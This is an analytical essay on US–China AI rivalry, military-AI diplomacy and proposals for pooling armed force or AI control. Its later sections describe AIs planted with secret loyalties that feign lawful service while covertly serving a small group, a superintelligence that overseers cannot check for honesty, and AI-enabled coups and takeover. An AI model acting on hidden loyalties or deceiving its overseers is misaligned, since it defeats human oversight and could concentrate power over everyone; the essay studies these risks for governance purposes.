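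The US government does not fully control the AI companies it depends on. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. If the government had developed the models itself, in a program like the Manhattan Project, it would not have needed a supplier's agreement on how to use them.

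China's leaders have said since at least 2019 that warfare is becoming "intelligentised", meaning that AI will be used in every part of it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents do (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). China's official defence budget for 2025 was about 1.78 trillion yuan, or roughly $245 billion, but the government doesn't publish how much of it goes to AI, so American planners have to guess.

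### How much each side hides

Secrecy is the sign of an arms race that least fits American and Chinese behavior. AI developers in both countries have been open in ways that had no parallel in the early nuclear arms race. Several leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which is why the British and American testing institutes could assess Kimi K3. American companies mostly keep their weights private but publish long reports on what their models can do and how they have misbehaved.

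Some openness is disappearing. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Companies in both countries also use their models for months before releasing them. A published model therefore shows only the minimum its developer is capable of, and a government worried about surprise will care more about the maximum.

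### Loss of control and the refusal to slow down

In February 2025 China signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. In July 2025, three days after Trump's action plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. In June 2026 Xi warned of a "loss of control" over AI, and a month later he called on countries to always keep it under human control.

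China has rejected calls to slow AI development. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment says in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that Beijing sees a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Soviet leaders saw Baruch's offer in much the same way. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave Beijing some grounds for suspicion in September 2026, when he called for the industry to pace itself but also wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible". China's foreign ministry answered that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the governance of AI.

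A government can sincerely fear loss of control and still refuse a slowdown on those terms. In Roussel and colleagues' model of a moratorium, it takes a much greater fear of catastrophe to make the state that is behind pause than to make the leading state pause. But Xi gives up nothing by warning about safety, and the warnings make China look responsible whether or not its leaders believe them.

American leaders have been blunter. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushed regulation would mean the United States "will lose the race to China". Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" that only China was happy about. At the Shenzhen summit he described AI as "almost completely good", but added that "we have to watch it".

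### Whether China is racing

Alex Capri, who lectures at the National University of Singapore, describes the two countries as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates to avoid falling victim to the other. The commission that asked for an AGI programme also assumed that China was competing to build AGI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, disputes the assumption. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) he argues that people in government, companies and think tanks connected with the United States largely created the story that the two countries are racing to superintelligence. He finds little evidence that China's leaders were pursuing a decisive strategic advantage through AI. He thinks the story is dangerous because it can be self-fulfilling. If American officials act as though China is racing, China has more reason to race, and each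 side can then cite the other's behaviour as proof.

The evidence on China's government mostly supports him. Its plans emphasize using AI more than building superintelligence, Chinese developers give their models away, and Chinese companies have not rushed to buy the chips offered to them. The strongest evidence against him is the stated goals of some of those companies. DeepSeek's founder has said that his goal is AGI, and in September 2025 the head of Alibaba announced a plan to develop superintelligence. These goals are not national strategy, but if one of these firms came close to achieving them, the Chinese state could take over its work far more easily than Washington could take over OpenAI's.

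A hidden programme is also possible. A very large one would need enough chips and power that outsiders could probably notice, and nobody has published convincing signs of one. A small team thinking about superintelligence for the army would leave no such signs.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument applies less well to the United States, where the president, the Speaker and an official plan all describe a race. If he is right, the danger comes from one side racing against an opponent it has partly imagined. Capri may also be wrong to call the contest a prisoner's dilemma, since Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence leaves open the possibility that China would prefer to hold back if the United States did.

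### What the two governments have agreed

The two countries held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not define human control or set up a way to check that it was maintained. Neither gave up much by agreeing, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision.

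In September 2026, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". After Xi's visit to the White House a few days later, the American government announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which used the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The next exchange was due by November. The Chinese account was vaguer, stating that the two countries "can continue their dialogue" and that AI must stay under human control.

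On 10 November Bessent said he hoped to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release, and to open a direct line for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not say whether the line was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

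Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi calling for them to coordinate against AI's safety risks. Bessent described the most specific result in a CNBC television interview, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not start major military operations on its own. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

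But no written statement from the talks included the agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. They have not said what counts as a major operation, or whether an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in ten seconds is "involved". In the accounts that followed the summit, neither government had announced a shared method of testing models or confirmed that the alert channel was open.

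On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced their first three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set out no steps towards limiting their arsenals, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump told Fox News that China had offered to stop building nuclear weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own, and that this was "a hard thing" for him to do. The American and Chinese armed forces held two rounds of talks in November on avoiding accidents and managing crises. By early December they had not finished a memorandum on accident prevention, partly because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

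Erica Lonergan classifies the September agreements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidents. The agreements set no limits and provide for no verification, so she does not count them as arms control. Confidence-building measures can come before real limits, as when the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed the ABM Treaty. Such measures can also substitute for limits that neither side wants.

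### Votes on autonomous weapons and military AI

Other governments have pushed for binding rules on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an agreement. A year earlier, the United States and Russia voted against a similar resolution, while China abstained.

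The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons then took up the issue in Geneva, where they met for five days in November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four others formally proposed negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked a treaty.

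Countries at the UN talks on autonomous weapons settled on a weaker mandate. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference replaced the word "negotiate" with "develop" after some delegations objected. Government experts now have two years to draw up an agreement and recommend whether it should be legally binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity.

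For years, China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons, but has defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover only weapons that, among other things, cannot be switched off once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would do little to restrict China's military.

Countries had divided along similar lines in February 2026 at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 of the 85 countries there signed its declaration on responsible use, even though it was not binding. Britain, France, Germany and South Korea signed, but the United States and China did not. Middle-sized powers seem more willing to accept limits than the United States and China, whose restraint would matter most.

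### Which theory the record fits

Both countries are rushing to arm themselves with AI, but neither hides its work, contrary to the third premise. Their conduct looks most like a technology race that includes a military competition. Jervis's security dilemma makes it worse, because each side describes its own measures as protection and treats the other's as a threat. The American controls were meant to keep China from catching up, but they also gave China a stronger reason to build an independent chip industry, which will in time make the controls less useful.

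The theory of an all-out race to superintelligence explains this behavior less well. It can explain the speeches in Washington and the rule on rented chips, but it has trouble explaining H200 sales, Chinese firms not buying the chips, and models that anyone can download. Realists can fairly point out that the two governments have agreed only to things that don't reduce their power. Liberals can reply that the two rivals still found it worthwhile to talk about accidents during a chip war.

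The behavior of the United States and China so far doesn't show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because states that distrust each other race in both games. The two games would lead to different behavior only if one state made a credible offer to stop, with inspections, and the other had to decide whether to accept. Neither country has made such an offer.

The record also covers only years in which neither government faced a rival close to superintelligence, and a state's behaviour can change quickly once its leaders believe a weapon can be built. In October 1939 President Roosevelt received a letter, signed by Einstein, warning that Germany might be able to build an atomic bomb. The committee he set up in response began with $6,000 for experiments. The United States showed hardly any sign of racing for the bomb in 1940, but by the end of 1945 it had spent about $2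 billion on it.

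## What could replace separate national armies

States that gave up their separate armies would have to decide who commanded the replacement and who controlled the strongest AI, because the AI's owner might be able to rule without an army. Under mutual restraint, states would keep their forces but restrict one another so tightly that none could attack. In a joint AGI project, they would build the AI together and leave their armies as they are. In a world state, they would hand their forces to a single authority.

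| | Mutual restraint | Joint AGI project | World state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commands armed force | Each state, within limits that the others check | Each state, until the project's AI outgrows the armies | The world authority |
| Who controls the strongest AI | No state by itself | The project's governing board | The world authority |
| What secret services do | Watch other states for cheating | Protect the project from theft, and watch outsiders and fellow members | Become police who look for hidden weapons and data centres |
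| What stops a defector | The other states acting together | Loss of access to the AI, or force | Police and the world army |

The people who propose these arrangements say little about spying, so the row on secret services is an inference from how each would work.

### Mutual restraint without a ruler

The American political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks states can leave anarchy without putting anyone in charge, an arrangement he calls "negarchy". In a review of *Bounding Power*, Deudney's main book on the subject, Inoguchi (2008) explains that order under negarchy comes mainly from members restraining each other, whereas in a hierarchy it comes from making some members obey the rest. Deudney draws on republican thinkers such as Montesquieu, who wanted to divide power so that nobody could abuse it.

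Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* summarises Deudney's argument that states have grown larger over the centuries because small ones could no longer protect their people from new weapons. The Second World War overwhelmed states of European size, and nuclear missiles then put even the United States and the Soviet Union at risk. The next step would be a world government. Deudney thinks its members could build it without the strong army and executive that an ordinary state can turn on its own people, because it would have no foreign enemies.

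He would strengthen arms control until every state, even the most powerful, depended on it for safety. His model is the early United States, where member states kept their own militias and the federal army still had only about 16,000 men in 1860. The arrangement lasted more than seventy years, until eleven states left the union and the federal government raised an army of about a million to bring them back. Mutual restraint can evidently last for generations, but it may still take a great deal of force to stop members from leaving.

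Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied republican ideas to superintelligence in a 2024 essay. Rendall and colleagues list them among the writers who think that whoever reaches superintelligence first might take over the world. Anyone who believes this and distrusts concentrated power can't accept giving the AI to one government, even a well-meaning one, so states would have to divide control of the AI itself. They could, for example, spread the chips for the largest training runs across several countries, so that no government could start a run without the others.

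In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose a more modest form of restraint, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. It would set standards, such as watermarks or special hardware, that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Companies would join to sell to member governments and stay in profitable markets. In Jervis's terms, the cartel would move AI from the case where weapons look alike to the case where states can tell them apart. The cartel would do little to restrain a member that expected to dominate the others by leaving.

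Rivals might also have an interest in restraining each other's military AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country should insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their military systems. A government could want this without trusting the other side's officers, as long as it thought a fully automated force would be worse. Trump and Xi's understanding at Shenzhen was consistent with this approach.

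Inoguchi praised Deudney's book but thought it left out how the world would get from anarchy to negarchy without much violence or a rigid hierarchy. AI makes this gap more serious, because states might have only a few years to build institutions that took the American states several decades to test.

### A joint AGI project

States that don't trust each other enough to disarm might still build AGI together. The project could then become a world government without anyone having planned it, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). Forethought is a research organisation that studies how societies could prepare for advanced AI. Its argument has three steps:

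1. Someone has to decide which rules the AGI follows. By default the project's governing board has the last word, including on changes to the rules.
2. If an intelligence explosion follows, the board controls a superintelligence and gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The board can then build its own army, disarm every other power without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. It could choose to give this power away, but nobody could make it do so.

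How likely this is depends on how fast, long and concentrated the intelligence explosion would be, which Forethought says nobody knows. But if this did happen, national armies would protect the project's members only until the project's AI could defeat those armies. By pooling their research, the member governments would also have pooled their armed force, even if they didn't realize it.

Forethought therefore wants the project to have a constitution fit for a government. It prefers governments to a private company, because a chief executive who controlled the AGI could ignore the board and become a dictator. It also prefers several governments to one, so that if one became authoritarian the others could resist.

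The participating governments would all be democracies. Forethought doubts that the United States would share power with the whole world. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of being governed by the armed forces or a strong leader, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a joint project. Forethought also argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens is a far larger step than moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion. This comparison treats each tenfold increase as equally important, but people in the excluded countries would get a vote only with the last step.

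Each member would have a fixed share of the votes. If votes were proportional to population, a country could seize control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. If every country had one vote, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. Fixed shares would avoid both problems, although Forethought admits that they could become very unfair as populations changed.

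Small differences in the members' shares could determine whether they share power or one country controls the project. Suppose a project has three members and decides by simple majority. If their shares are 51, 30 and 19 per cent, the largest member decides everything. If the shares are 45, 30 and 25 per cent, any two members can outvote the third, so all three have the same power.

Finally, the arrangement would be temporary. Forethought cites Intelsat as a precedent, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964 under interim rules. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes and gave up its majority when permanent rules took effect in 1973. Intelsat's other members had some leverage because they could eventually have launched their own satellites, but the other members of an AGI project might have none by the time its interim term ended.

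A country that contributed money or chips to a joint AI project, but had none of its own engineers running the AI, could find itself unable to leave. Something similar happened in the league that Athens and many smaller Greek cities formed against Persia in 478 BC. Most members came to pay money instead of supplying ships, so Athens ended up with the fleet. When the island of Naxos tried to leave, Athens forced it to stay, and in 454 BC the league's treasury moved to Athens.

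Forethought expects that the prospect of a world government could lead countries outside the project to steal the AI, cut corners on safety in their own projects, or attack. It proposes giving them large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty, but it doesn't explain what would make the assurances credible. China could hardly rely on a promise from a board on which it had no vote. Its surviving nuclear forces, or control over parts the project needed, would protect it better.

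### Craig's case for a world state

Campbell Craig argues that only a world state can solve the nuclear problem. He means an authority that has taken every nuclear weapon from existing states and can prevent anyone from building more. A state can safely give up its nuclear weapons permanently only if it is sure that all others have too. In 1946 the American military chiefs considered even a "99% guarantee" against cheating too weak. Craig thinks that only an authority able to search anywhere and overpower anyone could give a better guarantee, because nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide. A weaker regime would have to either fight any great power that broke its rules or give way to it.

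For these reasons, Craig rejects Deudney's proposal for restraint without a ruler. Deudney and John Ikenberry have called for a liberal world order, which Craig argues only the United States could lead. He also thinks China and Russia would refuse to join because they would see it as American rule, as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan. If they stayed out and kept their nuclear weapons, the liberal members would need a strong army to face them, and the world would still be in anarchy.

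Craig sees two ways for Deudney to get around this. Liberals could wait for China and Russia to become liberal, but that might never happen, and the danger would remain in the meantime. Or the United States could build nuclear forces so superior that it could coerce its rivals, but this might start the war everyone wants to avoid. Craig concludes that the great powers must instead agree on a world state that none of them dominates, before a nuclear war makes it too late.

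Craig's objection to American leadership is strong, and it applies equally to a joint AGI project run by democracies. It is weaker against a union that let China keep its political system and gave it a real share of control. Craig answers that the United States would not disarm under a regime dominated by Russian and Chinese officials. But this is at least as big a problem for his own proposal, because governments that would not trust an international agency with atomic research have even more reason to fear an authority with every major weapon on earth. He says that the great powers must compromise but doesn't say on what terms.

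Near certainty is also needed only if disarmament is complete. If two states each keep 200 warheads on submarines, the balance hardly changes when one secretly builds ten more, but if both have given up all their warheads, ten hidden ones make their owner the only nuclear power. States that all limit themselves to small, well-protected arsenals can therefore tolerate some cheating, though this leaves a risk of nuclear war that Craig thinks humanity should not accept.

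AI changes this comparison in two ways. A very large training run is harder to hide than a bomb, so states might be able to prevent one without an authority that could search everywhere ("Whether states could agree on limits and verify them"). But if someone trained a superintelligence in secret, a reserve of ordinary AI might not protect the other states the way 200 warheads would. The case for a world state would be strongest if training a superintelligence took so few resources that inspectors could no longer find the projects.

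A world state might not need to hold every weapon. In *The Universal Republic*, Koenig-Archibugi (2024) defines a state as an organisation that can make binding rules, enforce them and raise taxes. It can share the power to coerce with lower levels of government, provided it is strong enough to protect people from one another. His democratic world state could begin with the countries that wanted to join and admit others later. Voluntary membership answers the fear that countries would be forced to join, but Craig's problem would remain as long as a nuclear power stayed outside.

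Opponents of world government have long expected that trying to create one would cause war. Around 1306 the French lawyer Pierre Dubois wrote that any move towards a single ruler of the world would bring endless rebellions, which nobody could put down over such distances. Koenig-Archibugi quotes two modern objections. Waltz thought the prospect of a world government would invite states to prepare for "world civil war", and the philosopher Hannah Arendt feared a "nightmare of tyranny". AI and drones might make distant rebellions much easier to suppress, which would ease Dubois's concern but make the tyranny Arendt feared a more pressing one.

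### An army that cannot refuse

Every ruler so far has needed people to carry out orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways this limits governments. Soldiers, police and intelligence officers can refuse an order. They may also overthrow a government that mistreats them or the people they come from, or stand aside while someone else overthrows it.

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. The KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Such refusals are far from a reliable check on power. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the government replaced him and other units opened fire. Still, the Soviet hardliners and the Chinese government both needed enough people who would obey. An army of machines that followed every order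 would remove that need, and AI surveillance could help whoever controlled the machines break up protests before they grew.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how someone could prepare such an army in advance by giving AIs secret loyalties, an idea that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) relays. An AI with a secret loyalty could appear to serve the law while covertly working for one person or a small group. Because developers copy and build on existing systems, a few compromised ones could spread the loyalty through a whole workforce of AIs. Foreign agents or officials might plant it, but Davidson and his co-authors think the leaders of AI projects are the greatest risk.

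A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom might expose it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that a small group with very capable AI could stage a coup without them. It adds that a company could also gain power without a plot, if governments came to depend on its AI for critical operations.

A world army would be the most valuable target for such a coup. Whoever captured it would rule everyone, and there would be no foreign army to intervene. The resulting dictatorship might be harder to end than past ones because its AI soldiers would never age, desert or change their minds. This risk may be reason enough for people who value liberty highly to reject a world state, even if it would prevent a nuclear war.

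But the same danger exists inside every state that automates its own army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several people who could take over an automated force: an insider who plants instructions, the staff of the company that built it, a foreign hacker, or a sitting leader who wants to stay in office. A successful hacker would gain command of the army, not just disable it.

The people building AI have worried about this for years. In 2017 two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to a third, Elon Musk, about how to organise the company. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, they argued against a structure that would let him "become a dictator" if he chose to.

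Keeping separate armies makes a successful coup somewhere more likely, but each coup would put fewer people under a dictator. Suppose each of five great powers has a 20 per cent chance of falling to a dictator within fifty years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one falls is 67 per cent, while the chance that all five do is 0.03 per cent. If the five had merged into one state with the same 20 per cent risk, the chance of all their people living under a dictator would be 20 per cent.

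This benefit of separate armies disappears if one of the five has a decisive strategic advantage, because a coup there would then be as bad as a coup in a world state. Outside rivals also offer only limited protection to people who already live under a dictator. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia drove the Khmer Rouge from power in 1979, after their rule had killed well over a million people, but nobody has freed the North Koreans, whose rulers have nuclear weapons. Other countries can still take in refugees and show that a different kind of government is possible. A single world government could prevent both.

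### Dividing command

The usual remedy for a dangerous concentration of power is to split it. *The Enlightened Absolutists* cites the ancient historian Polybius, who thought Rome's republic was stable because its consuls, senate and popular assemblies could each obstruct the others. A pooled army could follow the same principle by requiring several governments to approve any large operation.

The difficulty is that a rule which makes abuse harder also makes it harder to stop a defector. Suppose five governments share an automated army. Each again has a 20 per cent chance of falling to a dictator who would misuse it, and an 80 per cent chance of approving action against a real defector. If they act independently, the number of approvals required has these effects:

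| Governments that must agree | Chance that enough would misuse the army | Chance that enough would act against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 67% | Over 99% |
| Three | 6% | 94% |
| Four | 0.7% | 74% |
| All five | 0.03% | 33% |

Requiring three approvals does well on both measures in this example, but requiring all five leaves the army idle most of the time. The UN Security Council has a similar problem because any of its five permanent members can veto action. Members could ease this trade-off by requiring more approvals to attack a country than to switch off a rogue data centre.

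The table's figures hold only if nothing can capture several governments' controls at once, as a secret loyalty in the army's AI would. If there were a 5 per cent chance that someone had planted one, the chance of misuse would be at least 5 per cent, however many governments had to sign. Members would therefore need AI from different developers, with each government free to inspect the others' systems. They might also keep enough human soldiers in important posts to stop an operation by refusing to take part.

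Dividing control of the most advanced AI within each country would also help. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, wants to split it between intelligence and civilian agencies, the executive and the legislature, and the government and outside organisations. A president who wanted to use AI for a coup would then have to win over more people. Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use its models for mass surveillance was a small example of such a check, though a company that can refuse a president may become too powerful.

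Governments in a race may object that divided control is slow. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) counters that an authoritarian state will always be better at centralising power, so a democracy that centralises its AI is competing where its rival is stronger. This is plausible for research and business, where many independent groups can try different ideas, but less convincing when an attack gives commanders only minutes to respond.

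Divided control might also fail because a superintelligence would be far more intelligent than the governments sharing control of it. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, observes that theories of government have always assumed rulers and ruled to be roughly equal in intelligence. Senators can judge whether a consul is lying, but five governments might be unable to tell whether a superintelligence was advising them honestly, and would then all approve whatever it proposed. An AI trained to refuse illegal orders would have a similar weakness, because the protection would depend on its judgement of what was illegal.

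### What smaller states could do

Most countries have no nuclear weapons and cannot build the strongest AI alone. Middle powers, such as Japan, Brazil or Poland, have sizable armies and economies but could not match a superpower that had superintelligence. They can look for a protector, join a shared project or form a coalition of their own.

Many states already depend on a protector for nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, Europeans asked whether an American president would risk New York to save Paris, and France built its own bomb partly because it doubted that he would. AI would deepen this dependence. If an ally ran its air defence on its protector's AI, the protector might be able to switch the system off or read everything that passed through it. The ally would then have the same reasons to obey as a state that had formally handed over its army.

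A seat in a joint project offers more influence, unless the voting rules ensure that the largest member always wins. Countries would do better to bargain over these terms early, while the project still needs their money, electricity and engineers.

A coalition of middle powers would aim to deter both the United States and China from dominating its members. France and Britain, which together have roughly 500 nuclear warheads, could supply nuclear deterrence if their partners believed they would use these weapons on other members' behalf. Open-weight models could help the coalition protect its networks without relying on an American or Chinese company.

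Its greatest leverage would be over chips, since the chip-machine maker ASML is Dutch and two of the three firms that make fast memory for AI are South Korean. Forethought mentions withholding such components as one way other countries could get access to a leader's AI. But the threat is also a stag hunt, because a country that stops selling while the others continue loses money and achieves nothing. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives Washington a way to retaliate. And the leverage would end once a leader's AI could design and build replacements.

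### Making states hard to attack

States might not need to pool their armies if new technology made attack hopeless. This is the bottom-right cell of Jervis's table, where countries can defend themselves without threatening anyone. Governments could fund software with fewer flaws, protected power grids, well-hidden nuclear forces and defences against disease before they fund weapons.

Some such defences work whoever the attacker is. Suppose each person infected with a new disease would infect *R* others, and clean indoor air and better masks block a share *c* of those infections. The outbreak shrinks if

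(1 − *c*)*R* < 1, or *c* > 1 − 1/*R*.

The defences must block more than two-thirds of infections if *R* is 3, and more than 90 per cent if *R* is 10. They work even if nobody knows who made the disease, and a country can install air filters without frightening its neighbours.

For defence to make separate armies safe, though, several things would have to be true:

- The defences must hold even against a rival with much better AI, or at least until other states catch up.
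- They must be in place before the weapons they are meant to stop.
- Poor and middle-sized countries must be able to afford them and check that they contain no hidden controls.
- They must not make attack easier. A missile shield fails this test if it lets its owner strike first and stop the few missiles that survive.
- They must work against attackers who do not fear retaliation.

The last condition matters because states are not the only danger. Fearon expects nuclear deterrence between great powers to survive AGI. He worries more that AGI will let individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that an AI outside human control might be impossible to deter or threaten. A state must rely on stopping attacks from such groups or AIs rather than deterring them, and even one successful attack could be catastrophic.

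It is too early to say whether AI will meet these conditions. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws suggests that attackers could have the advantage at first and that defenders may eventually gain it. States might therefore need restraint or shared control for a limited period and be safe with separate armies afterwards. That would favour temporary arrangements over a world state, which would be hard to dissolve once it held all the weapons.

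Strong defences would also protect bad governments. If no foreign army could invade and an automated police force could put down any revolt, a dictator would have little risk of being overthrown. A world of states that could not conquer each other might therefore avoid a single global tyranny but still contain many permanent national ones.
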